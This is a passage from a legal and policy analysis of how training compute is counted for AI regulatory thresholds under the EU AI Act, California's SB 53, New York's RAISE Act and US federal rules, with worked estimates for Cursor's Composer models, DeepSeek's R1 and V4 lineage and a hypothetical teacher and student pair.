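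A chain of modifiers could widen the gap. Suppose a base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and three companies modify it one after another, each adding just under a third of the compute of the model it received. The last model has a total of about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, yet none of the three has met the one-third test if each change is measured against the model received. It is unclear from the guidelines whether the last company should use that model or the first one as its baseline. The Commission could still rely on paragraph 62 if the capabilities had clearly changed. It could also be unclear whether one company's repeated small changes count together. They should, since otherwise the company could avoid the test by splitting the work.

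### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In July 2025 the European Commission expected few modifications to meet the one-third criterion, which it called "primarily forward-looking". Within a year, Cursor had released a model that easily met it.

Cursor, since renamed Grok Build, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming its base model in the announcement. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users found references to Kimi and asked about them. In a post that Dataconomy reproduces, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, then wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base and the rest came from Cursor's own training.

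On that figure, Cursor used about three times the base's compute, or nine times the one-third threshold. The successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same checkpoint, and Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's additional training at 85% of the total, or 5.7 times the base's compute.

Cursor doesn't say whether it compared operations, chip time or cost. A comparison in chip time would overstate Cursor's share of the operations, because generating attempts in reinforcement learning usually uses chips less efficiently than training does. It is also unsettled whether those attempts count in the one-third test when the original model has no systemic risk. But Composer 2 would still pass the test if only an eighth of Cursor's compute counted.

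Anysphere, which develops Cursor, would therefore be a provider under the criterion if Composer 2 is a general-purpose model on the EU market. Moonshot's involvement doesn't obviously change that. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor accessed the model through Fireworks AI's platform under an authorised commercial partnership. The Commission considers that control over the weights may be a factor in deciding who modified a model, but nothing in that arrangement suggests that Cursor was working on Moonshot's behalf.

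It is less certain whether Composer 2 is general-purpose, because Cursor specialised it in coding. The April draft included an example of a code-only model that might be too narrow to meet the definition. The July guidelines omit this example and state that text includes code. Composer 2 also started from a model with general abilities and may have kept many of them.

No exact FLOP figure is available for either model, but a rough estimate is possible. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a vendor's article, gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2, the model from which Moonshot made Kimi K2.5. With 32 billion active parameters, that comes to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reads Cursor's chart as showing 7.5% of Composer 2.5's compute for Kimi K2 and another 7.5% for Kimi K2.5. If that is right, the two stages took about the same amount:

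| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited from Kimi K2 and K2.5 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Cursor's own training | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Total | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |

On these estimates, Kimi K2.5 is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and both Composer models are above it even without the inherited compute. If Robinson's quarter covered only the second Kimi stage, however, Composer 2 would exceed the threshold only because paragraph 121 counts the inherited compute. Cursor's own training would be about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and the two Kimi stages would raise the total to 1.5 × 10^25. The estimates are too rough to establish that Anysphere had to notify the Commission, but they are high enough that it would need to do the calculation.

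The training compute of Cursor's next model should be simpler to count, because there will be no base checkpoint to include. The company is training the model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

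## Rules in the United States: California, New York and the federal level

California and New York set the threshold for their frontier AI laws at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The two laws define what counts in almost identical words, and both include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of an existing model. Neither mentions synthetic data or teacher models, although New York's law covered some distilled models when Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it. Federal rules with the same threshold appeared between 2023 and 2025, but none is in force.

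### The text of SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (section 22757.11(i)). Under the enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this total must cover the original training run, together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to a "preceding foundation model".

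The duties apply to frontier developers, which are defined separately. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the same specifications. Frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a frontier model, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. A frontier developer whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

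The text settles some components of training compute and leaves others open:

| Component | Basis in SB 53 | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Listed | Counts |
| Training of a base checkpoint by another company | "Original training run" of a "preceding foundation model" | Counts toward the model's total, but not toward the new developer's own compute |
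| Writing synthetic data with a separate model | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Running a teacher | Not mentioned | May count if the teacher runs as part of the student's training |
| Training a teacher | Not mentioned | Does not count |

### When another company trained the base

Who carried out the original run shouldn't affect the model's total. The definition doesn't limit a "preceding foundation model" to the developer's own earlier models, so it naturally covers an open model that someone else published. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* likewise describes the count as cumulative compute from initial training and later modifications.

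The test for the company is harder to apply. Suppose one company publishes a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and a second company trains it further with 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the modified model is a frontier model. But if "the person has used" means what it appears to mean, the second company isn't a frontier developer, because it has used only 3 × 10^25 operations itself. The first company isn't one either, because its own model is below the threshold, so nobody would have to report on the modified model.

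The alternative is to treat the inherited compute as the second company's own, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the specifications for a frontier model, which include the original run. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, concludes that the statute seems to count the base model's pre-training. On that view Airbnb, which makes heavy use of Alibaba's open Qwen models, might technically qualify as a frontier developer if it fine-tuned a large enough one for customer service. However, Curl quotes the phrase "pre-training, fine-tuning" as statutory text, though it isn't in the statute, and doesn't discuss the words "the person has used", which probably keep Airbnb out.

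The legislative history also supports looking at a company's own compute. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September 2025, describes a frontier developer as someone who trains or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required to meet that threshold". This is looser than the enacted wording, since a company can have access to a large cluster and use only a tenth of it. But it still refers to the company's resources, not to the compute used to train weights it downloaded. California courts can consult such an analysis when a statute is ambiguous, but the analysis has no legal force of its own.

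Even if the company test is read literally, the clause about preceding models still applies when a developer builds on its own earlier model, which is the usual case at large AI companies. It also applies when a company that is already a frontier developer because of its own flagship model fine-tunes another firm's model. If the combined compute exceeds 10^26 operations, the company has to publish a report on the fine-tuned model.

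The literal reading is also easier to apply. Curl notes that Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used for Qwen, so a company that fine-tunes a Qwen model may be unable to calculate the total. Under the literal reading, the company needs only its own compute, which it can measure, to determine whether it is a frontier developer.

Curl warns that if inherited compute doesn't count, companies such as Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey could deploy models near the frontier with little oversight. As a compromise, Curl proposes counting a model's cumulative compute but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. It would require changing the statute, because the present definition doesn't depend on a company's line of business.

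Corporate groups could create a similar gap. SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliated companies, but its definition of a frontier developer doesn't combine their compute. One subsidiary could pre-train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another could continue with 8 × 10^25 more. The model's total of 1.6 × 10^26 would exceed the 10^26 threshold, although neither subsidiary would have used that much. A court might find that one of them had initiated the whole project, or that one was acting for the other, but the statute has no rule for this case.

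Industry groups wanted more clarity about modified models for the opposite reason. In a joint letter that the committee reproduced, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked legislators to state that a frontier developer isn't responsible for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The definitions contain no such statement, but the duties refer to a developer's own frontier models, which probably has much the same effect.

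### Whether "shall include" covers synthetic data

The words "shall include" in SB 53 set a minimum for what counts. Courts usually treat a list introduced by "include" as open, so compute that isn't on SB 53's list can still count if the model was "trained using" it. The dispute is therefore about whether "trained using" covers the compute another model used to write the training text.

Compute used to generate training text is, in a loose sense, part of training, because the developer couldn't have carried out the same training without that text. The Legislature also wanted the law to track the frontier of AI research, and a narrow count could leave out a frontier model whose developer had moved much of its compute into data generation.

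The narrower reading is better, though. Courts often interpret a general phrase in line with the specific items beside it, and everything on California's list changes the model's weights, which generating data does not do. The list's omission of synthetic data is also modest evidence for this reading. California's legislators had the EU's AI Act in view, since the committee's analysis cites the Act's compute threshold, and the Act's preamble names synthetic data generation. But the analysis doesn't discuss synthetic data at all, so the omission may not have been a decision.

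The "computing for" reinforcement learning includes the compute used to generate the model's attempts at tasks and to run the reward model that scores them. Whether it includes the compute used to train the reward model is less clear. The reward model is a separate model, but if a developer trains it solely to score these attempts, that compute is used for reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense of the words. The EU guidelines expressly exclude compute used to train reward models, whereas SB 53 has no exclusions.

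SB 53 lists no exclusions, so developers have to decide whether to count evaluations, abandoned runs and recomputed activations. The statute refers to "the original training run" in the singular, which suggests that small experiments and failed attempts don't count. Chips recompute activations during that run, so a literal count would include those operations. A developer could follow the Frontier Model Forum's brief and leave them out, but California hasn't adopted the brief. The statute also doesn't set a margin of error like the EU's 30%. This matters only for a model close to 10^26 operations, where a third more or less compute can change whether the model crosses the threshold.

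The list has no cutoff date either. "Subsequent" fine-tuning counts whenever it happens, so a model can become a frontier model after its release. The reporting duty applies only to a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. A small fine-tuning run could therefore add to the total without requiring a new report.

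### Teachers under SB 53

The listed items don't include a teacher's training. A developer that trains a student from random weights doesn't modify the teacher, so the teacher isn't the student's "preceding foundation model". One could still argue that the student was "trained using" the teacher's compute. That argument is weaker than the one for synthetic data, because the teacher's training is one step further removed from the student and produced a different model with its own uses.

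The compute used to run the teacher is harder to classify, and the answer may depend on when the teacher runs. In on-policy distillation, the teacher runs while the student trains, so its forward passes can easily be described as computing for fine-tuning. If the teacher wrote a dataset a year earlier, its forward passes look more like data preparation. Timing would be an odd basis for the distinction, since the two methods could use the same amount of compute and produce equally good students, but the statute offers no clearer one.

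If a student starts from a pruned copy of the teacher's weights, the teacher's original training counts toward the student's total, because pruning and retraining are material modifications of a preceding model. A merged model's total should likewise include the original training runs of all its ancestors. SB 53 refers to "a" preceding model, but in California statutes the singular generally includes the plural.

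Curl argues that California may need to count a teacher's compute, because otherwise a developer could bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher and distilling it into a small model with frontier capabilities. This overstates the loophole for a developer that trains its own teacher. A company that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer even if it never releases the teacher. If the company is large, its safety framework must cover the teacher, including risks from internal use, and it must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. However, it avoids publishing a report on the student, the model that people use.

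The loophole is wider when the teacher model belongs to another company. A developer that trains a capable student on that model's answers may never approach 10^26 operations, in which case SB 53 imposes no duties on it.

### The fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047

California's earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047, treated modified models differently. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis, describes a separate test for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model. Fine-tuning with fewer operations would have produced only a "derivative" of the original. Under AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a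 later text, the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million to create a new covered model.

This test counted only the modifier's own compute, not the base model's. It resembles the one-third test that the European Commission adopted a year later, except that SB 1047 used a fixed amount. A modifier that knew the base model was covered could have applied the test without knowing exactly how much compute the base model took.

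The drawback was a gap just below the main threshold. Fine-tuning a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, using another 3 × 10^25, wouldn't have met the fine-tuning test because the base model wasn't covered. SB 53 adds the two amounts and classifies the result as a frontier model, but it has no equivalent rule for when the modifier takes over responsibility. If SB 53 had kept a separate fine-tuning threshold for companies, the dispute over "the person has used" would hardly arise.

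Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. SB 53 nevertheless kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and dropped the condition on training cost.

### Possible changes to California's definition

No California agency can settle these questions by regulation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust its scope, but legislators replaced that power with an advisory role for the state's Department of Technology. Each year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, the department must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but only the Legislature can change them. Curl's article incorrectly says the department can update the definition itself.

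The California Department of Technology accepted public input until 1 June 2026, according to its page for the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The state's register of agency reports shows the due date but no filed report in its entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. As of early December 2026, the department doesn't appear to have published recommendations or any guidance on counting upstream compute.

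The statute gives the department several criteria, and most of them favour a narrow count. Developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, the determination should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. A cloud provider that can check the size of a training run would have far more trouble finding out how much synthetic text the developer discarded or how many operations another company used to train a teacher model.

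The department must also ensure that the definition covers models at the frontier of AI development, which could favour counting more compute or using a different measure. According to the committee's analysis, the department can recommend criteria based on capabilities instead of compute. A capability test would cover a strong distilled model without anyone having to trace which models it was derived from.

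Other parts of California's government are proposing larger changes. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) announced recommendations for state safety standards, mandatory independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. The announcement doesn't propose a new way of counting compute, but it calls for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. If the Legislature took "all" literally, the 10^26 threshold would matter less. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), still lists which companies to cover among the decisions California has to make as it implements the law.

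### New York's distillation clause

New York addressed distillation more directly in the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the Legislature passed in June 2025 and Hochul signed on 19 December. The Act defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model produced "by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" at a compute cost above $5 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) compares this definition with California's.

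The clause classed the student as a frontier model because its teacher was one, without adding the teacher's compute to the student's. A developer therefore needed to know only whether the teacher was a frontier model, not how many operations had gone into training it.

A distilled model could meet the $5 million condition with far fewer operations than the main threshold of 10^26. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, $5 million buys 2.5 million GPU-hours, or about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a twentieth of that threshold. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the $5 million referred to the cost of the distilled model, so the cost of training the teacher didn't count.

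The definition of distillation was broad in some ways and narrow in others. In New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B*, knowledge distillation means any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The reference to output brought in ordinary synthetic data, so a developer couldn't avoid the clause by training on a teacher's text instead of its probabilities. But several kinds of student fell outside it or were hard to classify:

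- A student as large as its teacher, or larger, wasn't covered, even though such a student can outperform its teacher.
- On-policy distillation might not have qualified as "supervised learning", because developers often carry it out as a form of reinforcement learning.
- "Similar or equivalent capabilities" had no numerical test. DistilBERT would presumably have met it, but a student that matched its teacher only at programming would have been a matter for argument.

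The clause could also apply repeatedly. A distilled model that met the definition was itself a frontier model, so a smaller model distilled from it could be one too, provided it also cost more than $5 million. Adding up compute would not have had this effect, because the counted total can shrink with each generation of students.

The law's duties fell only on a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million on a single distilled model would have made a frontier model without taking on those duties. The clause therefore mainly affected companies that trained very large models and also released small ones, and companies that spent heavily on many distilled models.

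### The March 2026 amendment

Hochul signed this version on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and it never took effect. The amendment was introduced on 6 January and passed the second chamber on 11 March (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals and replaces the entire earlier article. Its definition of a frontier model follows California's, including the sentence on the original training run and later modifications, and no longer mentions distillation or the cost of compute. Some legal summaries written in 2025 still describe the repealed clause.

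| | RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | More than 10^26 operations |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | No equivalent of California's list | Expressly included |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million of compute, if the teacher was a frontier model | No separate rule |
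| Companies with the fullest duties | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |

Legislators don't seem to have given a specific reason for dropping the distillation clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains most of the changes as an effort to match California, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment the same way. The amendment removed the clause along with the rest of the old article, so its removal doesn't show that New York examined it and found it unworkable.

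Anyone who argues that New York's current definition covers a student model because of its teacher still has to explain why the Legislature deleted the words that said so. The deletion is weaker evidence about how to read California's definition, which predates the amendment and never contained such a clause.

The two states' definitions match, but Cooley notes that New York's law gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules, while California's gives no agency a similar power. The New York office could use that authority to explain whether running a teacher model counts, or whether a company that modifies a model has "used" the compute behind the base. It couldn't restore the old distillation clause on its own, because that would change the statute. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have issued any rule on counting compute. From 2028,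 the office must also publish an annual report, which can recommend changes to the law.

If the office adopts a rule, companies may well apply it in California too, because the wording is the same, but California's courts and Attorney General wouldn't have to follow it. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so more authorities could now interpret similar language.

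### Federal rules from 2023 to 2025

The states' threshold comes from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies developing the most capable foundation models to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

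The order's threshold provision didn't specify which operations count as training. It had no equivalent of California's second paragraph, so it was unclear whether even fine-tuning counted. It also gave no instructions for inherited weights, synthetic data or distillation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that US companies report quarterly if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. The proposal defined training as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power, with examples from both pre-training and fine-tuning.

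That definition would probably have excluded most upstream compute. A model isn't being trained when it generates synthetic data, or when it acts as a teacher and scores a student model's answers. Training the teacher would have been a separate run, which its developer would have had to report only if that run alone exceeded 10^26 operations. The proposal referred to runs that a company conducts, so a company that fine-tuned an open model would presumably not have had to count the original developer's run.

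Because the proposal used the training run as its unit, a company could also have argued that pre-training a model and then applying reinforcement learning were two separate runs. If the first took 8 × 10^25 operations and the second 5 × 10^25, each would have been below the threshold. California and New York add the two. The department never made the proposal final, and the order it was meant to implement is no longer in effect.

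The AI Diffusion rule, which the same bureau published in January 2025, mainly restricted exports of advanced chips. It also introduced a control on exporting the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted models with published weights.

An export control applies to the item being exported, not to the company that made it, so the question of which company had "used" the compute would have mattered much less than in California. The rule also exempted published weights, so anyone abroad could download an open model, however much compute had gone into it. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it.

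### The 2026 bills in Congress

Congress is considering new rules but had passed none of the main proposals by early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised act would set a federal floor for AI legislation and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that develop their own successors. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft.

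A federal definition of covered models would affect California even if it left the state's law in place. When the Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, it must align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the state law's purposes. A pending bill doesn't trigger this duty. If Congress enacted a definition that counted the compute used to generate synthetic data or train a teacher model, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same for California. If Congress instead copied the states' current wording, federal law would have the same uncertainties.

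## One model lineage counted under each rule

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published enough figures to count the training compute of one family of models from start to finish. The family starts with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a checkpoint that has only been pre-trained. DeepSeek made two reasoning models from it, R1-Zero and R1, and then trained several smaller models on R1's data, including some from Alibaba's Qwen family. The whole family took so little compute that these models stay below 10^25 FLOP under every rule.

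### The compute behind DeepSeek-R1

V3-Base is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, a version of NVIDIA's H100 made for the Chinese market, so each chip performed about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per hour.

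DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base. The model attempted each question 16 times, and software checked the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1 doesn't start from R1-Zero's weights. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and worked in four steps:

1. R1-Zero answered thousands of questions. DeepSeek kept the correct and readable answers, had DeepSeek-V3 (the finished chat model) tidy them up, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the result.
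2. It applied reinforcement learning to this model.
3. The model from step 2 answered a large set of questions several times each. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct answers and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation.
4. It fine-tuned V3-Base again, from its original weights, on these 800,000 examples and applied a second round of reinforcement learning.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) gives the GPU-hours used to train R1-Zero, create the data and train R1. The table converts these to FLOP using the FLOP per GPU-hour from V3-Base's pre-training.

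| Step | H800 GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base, pre-training | 2,664,000 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V3-Base, training on longer texts | 119,000 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 6 × 10^21 |
| R1 | 41,000 | 5 × 10^22 |

R1's own training took 1.5% as many GPU-hours as its base. Adding R1-Zero and the data brings the share to 5.3%.

The FLOP figures for the last three rows are probably too high, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it. A token-based estimate for R1-Zero supports this. Its training had 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or 5.3 million attempts. If each attempt averaged 8,000 tokens, the model generated about 43 billion tokens. Each token takes 10 operations per active parameter, which covers generating it, running a frozen copy of the model for comparison and updating the model. The total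 is about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about an eighth of the figure in the table, although this leaves out the attention computation, which adds more work for long answers.

Outside estimates made before DeepSeek published these details were much higher. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about five times the figure in the table. It assumed 65,536 attempts per step, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and named this as its largest source of uncertainty; DeepSeek actually used 512. Erben and colleagues' estimate that post-training took roughly 20% of R1's compute budget also looks too high, since everything after V3-Base comes to about 5% of the total GPU-hours.

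### R1 and the Qwen models under each rule

DeepSeek fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models and two of Meta's Llama models on the 800,000 examples, which contain about 4.3 billion tokens. For the largest Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, three passes over the data took about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. If Alibaba trained the base model on 18 trillion tokens, that took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1,400 times as much.

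| Model | Final run alone | EU cumulative compute | SB 53, narrow reading | Full ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| R1 | 5 × 10^22 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's data | 2.5 × 10^21 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^24 |

"Full ancestry" here means every training run and every batch of generated data behind the model, including the training of its teachers. No current rule requires this count. Even by this count, all three models are below 10^25 FLOP, and well below the American threshold of 10^26.

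The Llama model with 70 billion parameters comes closest to the threshold. If its base trained on 15 trillion tokens, the total for its full ancestry is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but this estimate is too rough to show whether the true total is over the threshold. Its EU total would be only about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, because that total leaves out the training of R1, its teacher.

The choice of rule matters more at the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, its rough test for a general-purpose model. R1's final run alone is below that threshold, although R1 is plainly general-purpose. Counting the training that produced V3-Base as well puts R1 above it.

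Some of R1's compute is hard to classify under the guidelines. Only text from R1-Zero went into R1, so R1-Zero's reinforcement learning looks like the training of a teacher, which a provider can leave out. A provider could argue that step 2 above also trained a teacher, because DeepSeek used the resulting weights only to generate data. But the Commission treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as development of the same model, so both could count. This choice changes R1's total by about 5% at most.

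Excluding reward models barely changes R1's total. DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers and another on 106,000 single answers. Even if every answer had reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, training both would have taken about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 0.01% of the total. The reinforcement learning method also needed no value function.

V3-Base shows why the Commission exempts public synthetic data. DeepSeek pre-trained it only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text, but found that some pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has no way to calculate the compute used to produce those answers.

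A full-ancestry count would also have to handle a loop. DeepSeek trained the chat model V3 partly on outputs from an early model in the R1 series, then used V3 to help write the data for R1. As with merged models that share a base, each training run should count only once.

DeepSeek used too little compute to fine-tune the Qwen models to count as their provider under the one-third test for downstream modifiers. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model took less than a thousandth of the compute used to train its base model.

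The Commission could still classify a model like R1 as having systemic risk because of what it can do. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute and that the AI Office can designate models based on capabilities.

### A developer's own count

In *Thomson*, a paper from Thomson Reuters, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a model for legal, tax and journalistic work that started from Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-397B. Using the Commission's method, they count about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP across its training stages and conclude that the model is well below 10^25.

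The figure of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP probably leaves out the base model. Qwen3.5-397B has 17 billion active parameters, so that much compute would be enough for only about 4.5 trillion tokens, far fewer than developers now use to pre-train a model of this class. The guidelines count the compute used to train inherited weights, so the total should be higher. The conclusion is still safe, because the base model would have had to train on about 94 trillion tokens to push the total past 10^25 FLOP.

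### DeepSeek-V4-Pro, just below the threshold

The choice of counting rule could change how a newer DeepSeek model is classified. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3 × 10^23 short of the EU threshold. If everything after pre-training took the same share as it did for R1, the total would be about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

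Much of that later work was training teachers. DeepSeek made more than ten specialist models from the base, for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then used on-policy distillation to combine their abilities in a single student model. Under the guidelines, DeepSeek can leave the specialists' training out of the compute total if they count as teachers, but it has to include the student's attempts, the teachers' scoring and the updates to the student.

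Distillation alone would close the gap after about 600 billion tokens if one teacher scored each token, or about 220 billion if ten teachers did. DeepSeek hasn't published the number.

DeepSeek trained V4 both to answer questions and to judge answers, so V4 also acted as its own reward model. Despite the exclusion for reward models, the better reading is that this training counts, because it updated V4's own weights.

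The estimate is also too rough to show which side of the threshold V4-Pro falls on. For Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed calculation gave about 7% more compute than the simple formula. The same correction would put V4-Pro's pre-training at 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, but the correction could be smaller because V4 uses a different design for relating tokens across long texts.

DeepSeek's next model may be far below the threshold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the new base model performs on par with V4-Pro's while activating at most 16 billion parameters per token. Pre-training it on the same 33 trillion tokens would take about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

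### A teacher and student in the EU

A made-up case shows the differences more clearly, because all its figures are known. Suppose a company trains a teacher and uses it to write part of the training data for a smaller student:

- The teacher has 400 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.
- It writes 10 trillion tokens, which takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The company keeps 5 trillion of them.
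- The student has 50 billion parameters and trains on 25 trillion tokens, including the 5 trillion from the teacher. This takes 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Both models use all their parameters for every token, and the teacher's prompts are short enough to ignore.

| What is counted for the student | FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Final run alone | 7.5 × 10^24 | No |
| EU cumulative compute, private data | 1.55 × 10^25 | Yes |
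| The same, but ignoring discarded text | 1.15 × 10^25 | Yes |
| EU cumulative compute, public data | 7.5 × 10^24 | No |
| EU cumulative compute, private data, if the student starts from the teacher's pruned weights | 6.35 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Full ancestry | 6.35 × 10^25 | Yes |

The student's classification depends on whether the compute used to generate its data counts. The student is presumed to have systemic risk if the company keeps the data private, but it falls below the threshold if the company publishes the data before training, even though its weights are the same.

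The discarded text doesn't change the result here. The student's own training is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, enough for the teacher to write 3.1 trillion tokens. The student trains on 5 trillion, so the total would exceed the threshold even if the company kept every token.

A generator with fewer than 125 billion parameters could have written all 10 trillion tokens without taking the student's total past the 10^25 threshold. A company near the threshold therefore has a reason to use a smaller generator, and Niklaus and colleagues' experiments suggest that this need not make the data worse, at least for rewriting web pages.

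If the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, the company would have to run the teacher over the whole training text. For 25 trillion tokens, that would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the student's total would be 2.75 × 10^25 FLOP.

Starting from the teacher's pruned weights has the largest effect, because the teacher's training then counts. It raises the total from 1.55 × 10^25 to 6.35 × 10^25, even if the student's later training is the same. Publishing the data would no longer help, because the total would still be 5.55 × 10^25.

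### Comparison with the 30% margin

The EU's 30% margin of error is too small to cover most of these differences. If the true total is 1.55 × 10^25 FLOP, the lowest estimate within the margin is about 1.19 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold. A provider that reported only the final run would omit 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 107% of its reported figure.

Ignoring the discarded text comes closer. The provider would report 1.15 × 10^25 and omit 4 × 10^24, which is 35% of the reported figure and just outside the margin. If it had kept three-quarters of the text instead of half, the omission would be about 12%.

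Among the real models, R1 is too far below the threshold for the margin to matter, although the disputed parts of its total are well within it. V4-Pro's pre-training estimate is only 3% below the threshold, so ordinary measurement error could put the model on either side.

### The same case at the American threshold

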